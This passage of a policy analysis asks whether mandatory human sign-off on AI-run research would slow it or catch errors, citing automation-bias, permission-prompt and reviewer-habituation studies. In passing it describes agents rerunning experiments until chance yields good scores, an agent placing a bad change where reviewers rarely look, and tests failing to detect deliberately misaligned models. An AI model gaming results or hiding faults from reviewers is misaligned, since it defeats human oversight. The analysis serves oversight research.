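The supply of chips may be the bottleneck in AI research. Suppose the invented company has only enough chips to run 40 experiments at a time, or 160 a day. Its ten reviewers, at half an hour per request, can also clear 160 a day. The same reviewers who had cut research to a fifth would now barely slow it, because projects would spend a day waiting for approval that they would otherwise have spent waiting for chips.

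There are reasons to think real labs are in a similar position. Pistillo and colleagues call computing power a clear limiting factor and cite an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown. It includes a thought experiment in which the world's most brilliant people all work at one leading lab, but with a hundredth of its computing power, and progress is probably slower than it is now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has really improved a model. Large training runs can last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, which leaves ample time to review plans for the next run while the current one is using the chips.

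The evidence is mixed, however. Chan and colleagues conclude that if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software improvements alone could not cause an explosive acceleration, because computing power would run short. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and may get better at it. They may also be able to avoid some long runs by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds a good chance that computing power would not slow such an explosion until its late stages.

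How much a sign-off rule would slow research depends on whether chips are the real constraint. If they are, careful review adds little delay, but research is also less likely to get beyond the control of the people doing it. Review will hold research back much more if chips are not the constraint, so the rule would cause the most delay in the situation its supporters worry about. Companies would then also have the strongest reason to get around it.

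### Two readings of Anthropic's prediction

In an essay, Anthropic says it expects engineers to stop writing code and only review it when AI's code is as good as theirs. It predicts that if they can't keep up with Claude, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development." Anthropic already has a bottleneck in code review, which it describes as an example of Amdahl's law in an organisation.

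A supporter of sign-off could welcome the prediction. If research can go no faster than people can review it, its pace is limited by human understanding, and a rule could keep that limit in place even when companies would prefer to drop it. Anthropic itself thinks the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and mandatory review would provide part of that option.

But businesses try to remove bottlenecks, and Anthropic writes that finding and fixing them may become the most important skill an organisation can have. It had already started working on the human review bottleneck before it made that prediction. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, Anthropic's March 2026 product announcement, describes a team of agents that looks for bugs before a person decides whether to approve a change. Anthropic also uses the product on nearly all of its own pull requests.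 The agents' review takes about 20 minutes on average. A person must still approve each change, but the agents take over much of the examination that makes human review slow.

*Human-Guided Agentic Research*, a proposed programme of work on how people can direct research agents, argues that calling human review a "bottleneck", rather than a way to guide the research, sets people up to be automated away. It also criticises the assumption that people should come in only at the end, when the agents have already chosen what to explore and what to ignore.

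The rule's wording probably matters less than the company's incentives. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that a company may be able to oversee its research and still not do so, because oversight takes money and time. A law could stop a company from removing the human reviewer, but it would be harder to stop the company from shrinking the reviewer's job, as the invented company did when it cut reviews from thirty minutes to six. To slow research, the rule would have to protect the examination as well as the signature. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) similarly argues, of the IDAIS red line on self-improvement, that approval of AI-written work is meaningless if the approver does not understand it.

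### Would an aggressive company notice?

A sceptic can reply that requiring a person only to approve requests would barely slow a company determined to go fast. The company could employ approvers in shifts, give them five minutes per request, and choose people who rarely say no. On the figures above, this would slow its research by 1% to 2%, and by less if it also batched the requests.

A rule that requires only a signature for each experiment seems unlikely to slow research much if experiments take hours. The relative slowdown grows as steps get shorter. If an agent needs only six minutes per step, a five-minute approval nearly doubles the time, even if the approver reviews nothing. The company would then want to request approval for several steps at once, so the slowdown would depend heavily on whether the rule allowed that.

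The objection also depends on approvers being willing to approve work they haven't examined. Some will be reluctant, especially if they would be held responsible for an accident, and their caution would bring back some of the preparation and rework that rubber-stamping removes.

Forecasts of explosive AI progress don't show how much an approval step would slow research. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the chance that software improvements alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50%. That estimate leaves out human bottlenecks such as regulation. The paper says acceleration is less likely once these are counted, but doesn't estimate by how much.

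Mandatory sign-off would at first cause almost no delay to the largest decisions, whatever the company's attitude. Pistillo and colleagues find that people at frontier companies still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, including those about expensive training runs and the deployment of new models. Requiring sign-off for these decisions would not slow or change research until a company would otherwise have handed them to AI. By then the rest of the work would probably be much faster, so each day spent waiting for a person would hold up far more research than it does now.

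## Do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes or defer to it?

A sign-off rule adds only a short wait unless approvers notice when an AI system's work is wrong and are willing to refuse it. Psychologists have studied a similar task since the 1990s, mostly in cockpits and hospitals, by giving people machine advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice without checking it, or even when other information contradicts it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An approver in an AI lab would make a commission error by accepting an agent's false claim that an experiment had worked, and an omission error by overlooking corrupted training data because the monitoring software had not flagged it.

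### Simulated flights

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, during which they followed a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button at certain points on a map. Half had a computer aid that signaled when a gauge or the map called for action. The experimenters told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong but the gauges and the map were always right.

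*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, compares students who monitored gauges and a map with an automated aid to students who did so without one. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to mention six and gave a wrong instruction about six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although checking the gauges or the map would have exposed each one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

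Students who used the aid still did better overall because it was usually right. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. But a sign-off rule is meant to catch the machine's mistakes, and the aided students did far worse than the others when the aid was wrong.

These were undergraduates earning course credit, and no real aircraft was at risk. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related trial in which pilots did no better. During a simulated flight, a false message warned of an engine fire. Almost all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire they could check. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

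Skitka's team also tried some simple remedies on another 144 students. Neither kind of error changed significantly when students worked in pairs rather than alone, when the experimenters told them that they must verify the aid's instructions, or when the word "Verify" appeared next to each instruction. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but did not reduce omission errors.

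This is discouraging for sign-off, because a second signature and an order to check are the easiest things for a rule to add. But the pairs were a weak test of double approval, because the two students shared one task and the second had multiplication problems to solve at the same time. The EU's rule on biometric matches, by contrast, requires two people to confirm each match separately.

### Doctors and wrong advice

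Healthcare studies suggest a smaller average effect. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) reviewed 74 studies from several fields and combined the four that were similar enough, all in healthcare. Three tested doctors who read heart traces with or without a computer's interpretation, and one tested how well health workers spotted errors in drug infusions with computer or handwritten orders. People who received wrong computer output were 26% more likely to make the wrong decision than people who worked without it (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%).

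People given wrong computer output made the wrong decision 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the others, so most of their mistakes would probably have happened anyway because the cases were hard. Similarly, a reviewer who approves a flawed experiment may simply have failed to see the flaw, and would have missed it in a colleague's work too.

A cleaner measure of deference is how often people give up a correct answer after seeing wrong advice. In the four studies Goddard found that used this measure, people did so in 6% to 11% of cases. They also corrected their own mistakes with the computer's help, and did this more often than they gave up correct answers. In one of these studies, clinicians' share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 7% of cases.

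*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were deliberately wrong.

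| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study. Experience helped, but even these radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

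The exact figures probably don't apply outside the experiment. The AI system was fake, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, and 30% of its later suggestions were wrong, which would be a very poor record for a real product. The main comparison is also between images with right suggestions and images with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how many of the twelve the radiologists would have got right on their own.

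Experts did better in a smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 false-alarm readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions. Nine readers are too few to settle whether expertise protects people from automation bias, but the result makes it hard to claim that everybody defers.

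### Changing the wrong things

Reviewers can fail without deferring to the machine. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American high-school students had done in a national maths test. For each student, participants saw nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background, and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. Of the participants, 108 had to accept the estimates and 184 could change them.

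The people who could change the estimates did so 63% of the time, so they were not rubber-stamping them. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for the group that had to accept the estimates.

Participants also intervened slightly less often when the error was large. Sele and Chugunova counted an error as large if the estimate was off by at least 26 percentiles. Participants changed 60% of these estimates and 64% of those with smaller errors. When they did change an estimate, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles if the error was large and 11.3 if it was smaller. The gap of four percentage points is small, but for review to be a useful safety check, people would need to change estimates with large errors much more often than the rest.

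Deference to machines explains little of this, since participants were as likely to change the model's estimates as another person's, though they changed the model's by slightly less. More likely, they could not tell which estimates were badly wrong. They had the same nine facts as the model, so a student whose profile misled the model would probably mislead them too. They also got no feedback during the experiment.

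An approver who sees only an agent's summary of an experiment is in much the same position. They might refuse or amend many requests without making the research safer. A sign-off rule would then slow research, because researchers would have to redo work, but it would not catch the most serious mistakes.

### Programmers and coding agents

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) is the closest experiment to the daily work of an AI lab. Thirty-six people with varying programming experience did a series of Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent produced correct code, in some a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in some a silent defect that passed them. The researchers logged participants' on-screen actions, tracked their gaze and pulse, and asked how confident they were.

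Participants readily noticed faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed defects that didn't make a check fail, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Many of these participants had tried to check the work. Some ran generic checks that gave no evidence about the fault, and some found evidence of it but misread it. So neither a reviewer's confidence nor a log of their activity is good evidence that a review worked.

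Earlier interviews for the same project, with twelve regular AI users, suggest the same thing. Several said they had noticed their own carelessness only after something went visibly wrong. One recalled that an invented citation "snapped me out of it". Another described asking an agent to build something, checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code.

Many of the faults that matter most in AI research cause no visible error. If an agent reruns an experiment until chance produces a good score, as both models in Owen and Bye's test did, the code runs and the checks pass. Pistillo and colleagues quote an industry warning that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand", or rely on models for tasks that affect the integrity of safety tests. However, Dissanayake and colleagues gave people small tasks in a laboratory, whereas an engineer who has to work with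 the code for years has more reason to read it and knows the surrounding system better.

Programmers later correct some of the AI suggestions they accept. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that developers accept AI suggestions easily but end up keeping only 52% of them. But a correction comes too late if the suggestion has already affected a large training run.

AI reviewers can also find bugs that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on real bugs, half of which human reviewers had found before the code was merged and half of which had come to light only afterwards. The five most important findings of the best agent, Claude Opus 5, covered 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those that they had not. People and agent together would therefore have caught 82.1% of all the bugs, against 71.9%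 for the agent alone. (The test can't show how good human reviewers are, because its design fixes their score at 50%.)

The combined figure assumes that people keep reviewing as carefully as before. The agent missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught unaided. If reviewers start to check only the code the agent flags, they will make omission errors and let some of those bugs through.

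### When people override the machine

The best evidence that people can resist a machine's mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. The tool also labeled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

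The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done in 11,802 cases. Workers had investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake.

The call workers were even better at noticing risk that the score had missed. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. They were about equally likely to investigate a case that should have had the mandatory label, however low its displayed score was. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the social workers who visited the families offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low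 and in 15% of the others. So the call workers seem to have had good reasons when they ignored the tool. They did not ignore it in general, since their decisions followed the correct scores more closely after it was introduced.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that this went so well because the workers had information from the call itself and could open the original records, which were often right where the score was wrong. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study analyzed past events rather than a planned experiment, so it can't show which of these advantages mattered. Most of the scoring errors were also small. But the workers were professionals making decisions about real children, so the study is better evidence about conscientious experts than a laboratory experiment with students.

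Reviewers may also do better if they form their own judgement before seeing the machine's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in mock criminal cases, and wrong AI advice did more harm when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists rated each breast before seeing an AI system's output, then changed 9.7% of their ratings after seeing it. The share of suspicious cases they identified rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, measured against expert consensus, and they did not become worse at recognising harmless ones.

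A much larger test, a randomised trial in Sweden, assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI marked suspicious areas for radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the usual reading by two radiologists. False alarms did not increase. They probably would have if radiologists had accepted every mark the system made.

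These results are compatible with those of Dratsch and colleagues. Suppose a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, and radiologists rate 80% of images correctly when it is right but only 20% when it is wrong. They would be correct 78.8% of the time, close to the 80% they would reach with a tool that was never wrong. The Swedish trial found that radiologists and AI work well together, but it did not measure how often radiologists catch the AI system's mistakes. Because those mistakes are few, radiologists could handle them poorly and still have a high average.

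### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. The policies are based on the assumption that people can do this, but Green argues that most of the evidence suggests they can't. Green concludes that the policies give governments false confidence to adopt flawed or controversial systems, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility when something goes wrong.

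Sele and Chugunova's experiment offers some support for the point about false confidence. Participants who had to accept an estimate chose the statistical model over another person 66% of the time. Those who could change the estimate chose the model seven percentage points more often. They also rated their confidence in their predictions at 48 out of 100, against 41 in the other group, although their predictions were less accurate.

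If regulators react the same way, a weak sign-off rule could speed up automated research. A government that would otherwise have restricted a fully automated lab might accept it because a named person approves each step, and the company could cite that approval in its defense after an accident.

The Allegheny study is the most direct reply to Green. Some people do catch a machine's mistakes, under conditions an employer can partly provide, so the better response to weak oversight may be to improve it. Another reply is that oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Sele and Chugunova mention human agency, accountability and legal safeguards, and their participants strongly favoured keeping a person involved in important decisions. A signature shows who is responsible for a decision even if it does not improve the decision, and responsibility may make people more careful.

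Green also keeps a role for human judgement. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public would review both before the agency went ahead. The nearest equivalent in an AI lab is a single well-prepared decision about whether a new model may do research, with evidence that its supervisors can catch its mistakes. The analogy is limited because Green writes about agencies that haven't yet adopted a system, while AI labs already depend on theirs.

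### From single cases to research

In nearly all these experiments, somebody knew the right answer. Some questions about AI research also have right answers, such as whether code does what its description claims or whether an agent reported all of its runs. An approver with access to the records can check these, just as Skitka's students could check the gauges. The experiments suggest that many approvers won't, particularly if the summary reads well and the automatic tests pass.

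Other questions require a forecast, such as whether a training run will be worth its cost or produce a model that is safe to use. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that research on automation bias has mostly used questions with knowable answers. Research on forecasts has more often found algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a machine after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. So people who approve large training runs might refuse too often rather than too seldom, which would slow research more than the experiments on automation bias suggest.

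AI research also lacks instruments that are always right. Its nearest equivalent to the gauges is a set of tests, and AI systems increasingly build these tests and summarise the results. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned (to pursue goals their developers did not intend). An approver who relied on those tests could read every result carefully and still find nothing wrong, so catching such a model would require better evidence.

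Mistakes in automated research may also be harder to spot than the ones in these cases. Experimenters decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong, and the fault in Allegheny County was an accident, but an agent trying to get a bad change approved could put it where reviewers rarely look. Mandatory sign-off would send every request to a person, who might still examine only the parts that monitoring software had flagged.

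People who approve research have some advantages over the people in these experiments. A student in the flight simulator had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while someone approving a large training run could take days, question the team, and have another group repeat the key result. They can also ask for more evidence before deciding, which most of the experiments did not allow. Senior researchers today have years of experience from before agents did most of the work, like the call workers who had learned their job without a score.

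The percentages from cockpits and clinics are therefore a poor guide to how often an approver in an AI lab would miss a mistake. The tendency to catch visible faults more often than silent ones seems more likely to carry over, since it also appears among programmers using current agents, and people know where to look when a check fails. If it does carry over, approvers will mostly stop work that has visibly failed, which researchers would usually have fixed without any rule, while many silent faults will pass, delayed only by the wait for a signature.

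## Do reviewers approve more as they gain experience?

Most of the experiments on deference took an hour or two, but a person who approves AI research might do it for years. Practice could make them better at spotting an agent's mistakes, or it could teach them to expect that nearly every request is fine. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how people respond when its programming agent, Claude Code, asks for permission to run a command or change a file.

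### Permission prompts

Users accept 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. The increase is weak evidence that users approve more as they gain experience, because many new users joined in between and Anthropic does not say whether it calculated both figures the same way.

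Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so a 97% approval rate isn't alarming in itself. How people respond to dangerous commands matters more. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so attention seems to fade within a single sitting.

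The testers had none of their own work at stake, which probably made them more careless than usual. If the people who got through 50 prompts clicked quickly from the start, the fall also overstates how much any one person changed. Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, "auto mode", in which software approves or blocks each action. The software blocked 89% of the same commands.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks, against 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic describes plan approval as moving oversight from single steps to the overall strategy, where it finds that users most want to use their judgment. Users often reject a plan because they wanted something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, but it does suggest that they read plans. An approver in an AI lab might likewise give more thought to a proposal for a month of experiments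 than to the four-hundredth experiment.

### Fading attention or a wider view?

Claude Code users become more likely to let the agent run without approvals as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (a turn is one stretch of work between stops), compared with 5% for new users.

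One explanation is that people get tired of prompts and switch them off. Anthropic prefers another, that people stop approving each step and instead watch the whole task, stepping in when something goes wrong. This would be a reasonable way to supervise, because individual steps can look fine while the task goes astray. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked.

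Interruption rates don't settle whether reviewers approve more as they gain experience. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing the next one, but a user who has turned approvals off has to interrupt it. The interruption rate would therefore rise as people turned approvals off, even if they objected as often as before. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. When Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, the most common was the user wanting to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

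*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, gives some support to the less flattering reading. Of the respondents, 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more freedom tended to approve more actions without close review, and they did not make up for it with extra safeguards. But 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Wu and colleagues leave open whether these are the same people who approve without looking closely.

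Knowing the dangers did not seem to make developers review more carefully. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had used agents. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show that experience changed anyone's behavior, but it suggests that a warning or a training course would be a weak remedy.

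Anthropic concludes from its own data that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the experiment with the testers also supports it. The argument is weaker for large training runs, where mistakes cost much more to undo.

### The same reviewers over seven months

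Anthropic's autonomy data compare users with different amounts of experience, whereas *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time. The study covered 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

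The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. (The rest were mostly comments without a verdict.) About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less approving. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews and 0.79 in the last tenth.

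Yu and colleagues think the most likely cause of the rise in approval of agent-written pull requests is habituation, meaning that reviewers looked less closely after many good experiences. The pull requests had not become smaller, and reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months. A reviewer's number of past reviews also predicted approval better than the date did, which suggests that the reviewers had changed more than the agents.

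That conclusion seems too strong. Each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate. A reviewer who gets to know an agent may also learn which tasks to give it, and its pull requests would then improve as the reviewer gains experience. Fewer comments could reflect less attention or better code. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the code had improved.

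Meanwhile, the typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because requests sat in longer queues. So a sign-off rule may not cause less delay even if reviewers approve more often.

### Patent examiners

Patent offices have employed human approvers for much longer than AI companies have. An examiner decides whether an invention is new and not obvious, mainly by searching for similar earlier inventions. The applicant writes the request and wants it approved, much as a research team would under a sign-off rule.

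In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, Lemley and Sampat (2012) followed 9,846 US patent applications filed in January 2001 to a final result. Examiners with less than two years' experience granted about 66% of the applications they handled. The rate was 6 percentage points higher for examiners with two to four years' experience and 11 points higher for those with five years or more. Among granted applications, examiners with at least eight years' experience were 13 points more likely than the newest ones to have raised no objection. They also cited fewer earlier patents, which suggests that they searched less.

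Senior examiners do not seem to have received better applications. Lemley and Sampat asked roughly two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors how applications are assigned, and learned that most supervisors go by the last digit of the application number. The applications that went to senior and junior examiners were also similar in length and in most other respects.

The most informative check compared US decisions with those of the European Patent Office, which had ruled on 2,140 of the same inventions. US examiners with at least eight years' experience were 12 percentage points more likely than the newest to grant a patent that the European office had refused, but experience made no significant difference for inventions it had approved. So the extra approvals were concentrated among the more doubtful applications. The European office isn't always right, but this pattern is hard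 to reconcile with the idea that experienced examiners are just quicker to recognise a good invention.

Examiners who would leave within about five years granted as many applications as colleagues with similar experience, and were more likely to grant them without an objection. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that strict examiners leave early.

Lemley and Sampat observed each examiner at only one time, so this doesn't prove that examiners get tired of saying no. The difference could also arise because senior examiners have less time per application, may know less about recent technology, and can eventually sign off without a colleague checking their decision. Signing off alone can't explain all of the difference, because approval was already higher among examiners with two to four years' experience, and only about a tenth of them could do so. An AI lab would probably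 also give its senior approvers more work and check them less.

### Drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when they order a drug that could harm the patient, for example because it reacts badly with another. Doctors can usually override the warning with a click or a short reason. Van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review of earlier studies, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings.

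Many of these overrides are sensible. The software often warns about a reaction that is unlikely, or about drugs that the patient has taken together for years. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) examined a sample of overrides from outpatient clinics and judged about half of them appropriate and the rest inappropriate.

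Evidence that doctors override alerts more often with exposure is mixed. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) found that primary care clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially when the same alert was repeated for the same patient. But it found no sign that clinicians became less responsive to a newly introduced alert over the following months. The number of repeated requests may therefore matter more than time in the job. This is consistent with the behavior of Anthropic's testers, who refused less often as a single session went on.

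### What a rising approval rate can mean

An approval rate depends on how much of the submitted work is faulty and how many of the faults reviewers catch. Suppose that reviewers never refuse sound work. Then

approval rate = 1 − (share of requests that are faulty × share of faults caught).

A rising approval rate doesn't show whether the agents have improved or reviewers are paying less attention. If 10% of requests are faulty, and reviewers catch 60% of those and approve everything else, they approve 94% of requests. The rate would rise to 97% if only 5% of requests were faulty, or if reviewers caught only 30% of the faults. Out of 1,000 requests, the number of faulty ones approved would fall from 40 to 20 in the first case and rise from 40 to 70 in the second.

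Reviewers refuse some sound work, and they may do so less often as they learn what an agent does well. This is another innocent explanation for rising approval. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why approval rises | Faulty share of requests | Share of faults caught | What else should show up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents do better work | Falls | Stays the same | New reviewers approve more too |
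| Researchers prepare requests better | Falls | Stays the same | Researchers drop or fix more work before asking |
| Reviewers learn what they can trust | Stays the same | Stays the same | Fewer refusals of sound work, and as much time as before on risky requests |
| Reviewers lose vigilance | Stays the same | Falls | Less time on risky requests as well as safe ones |

A company could collect most of these data. It could have a second team re-examine a random sample of approved requests with plenty of time, or give new and experienced reviewers the same requests without telling either group what the other decided. It could also trace later failures back to the requests that reviewers approved, though some faults would take months to appear. The most direct way to measure the share of faults that reviewers catch is to plant known faults, called seeded errors, in the queue.

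Reviewers may approve more for several reasons at once. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on its users' hardest tasks doubled. Better work probably explains much of that fall, but it would also have given people less reason to keep checking.

### Losing the skill to review

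A reviewer can pay full attention and still miss a fault because they no longer understand the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, that half averaged 50% and the other half 67%. They concluded that AI use "impairs conceptual understanding, code reading, and debugging abilities", as quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Using the assistant also didn't save a significant amount of time on average.

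Reviewers need to be able to read code and find bugs. But the experiment shows people failing to gain these skills, not losing them, and results from a short session with an unfamiliar library may not apply to engineers who work on the same system for years. The concern is mainly that future reviewers may not get the chance to learn the work by doing it.

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out growths. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The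 examinations were not randomly assigned, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A newer Norwegian trial did not find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

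The Norwegian result makes a large and general loss of skill less likely, although a sample of 13 doctors is too small to rule out a smaller one. The experienced doctors may never have come to rely on AI, since it didn't improve their results while they had it. The doctors in both countries also kept doing examinations themselves, whereas somebody who only approves an agent's research gets much less practice.

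Two OpenAI researchers already describe this happening. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, who writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take real ownership of models' work. The other, known online as roon, recalls that people were still reading the code perhaps one or one and a half model generations ago. These are two people's impressions, but they suggest reviewing habits can change within a single model generation.

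### From one model to the next

Suppose each new model makes fewer mistakes and reviewers catch a smaller share of them. In the invented figures below, each refusal causes 20 hours of rework, and reviewers refuse only faulty requests.

| Model | Faulty requests per 1,000 | Share caught | Requests refused | Faults that get through | Average rework per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 | 72 minutes |
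| Second | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 | 24 minutes |
| Third | 20 | 10% | 2 | 18 | 2 minutes |

By the third model, reviewers refuse so few requests that the sign-off rule slows research mainly by making people wait for a signature. Fewer faults get through per 1,000 requests, so the company can fairly argue that its research is safer than before, but almost none of that improvement comes from the reviewers. If the third model sends ten times as many requests, 180 faults get through, and a more capable model's faults may do more damage.

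The drift would be most dangerous when a new model arrives. Reviewers may have good reason to trust the old model, but the new one can fail in ways the old one never did, and its requests will look the same. Yu and colleagues found weak evidence that leniency carries over from one agent to another. Among people who had reviewed more than one company's agent, approval rose by about nine percentage points for each of three agents but fell for a fourth, and the numbers were small.

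High approval rates also give companies a reason to remove the approval step. Anthropic cited the 97% figure when it made auto mode the default for many customers. Auto mode is already the default for Claude Code inside the company.

Reviewers should be less likely to approve out of habit when the rules require few decisions. Somebody who approves two large training runs a year won't click through them as testers clicked through their fiftieth prompt. But they would get little practice at rejecting runs, and they could still lose the knowledge they need, because each run would depend on a growing amount of work that only AI systems had examined.

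## What happens to review when there is more to review?

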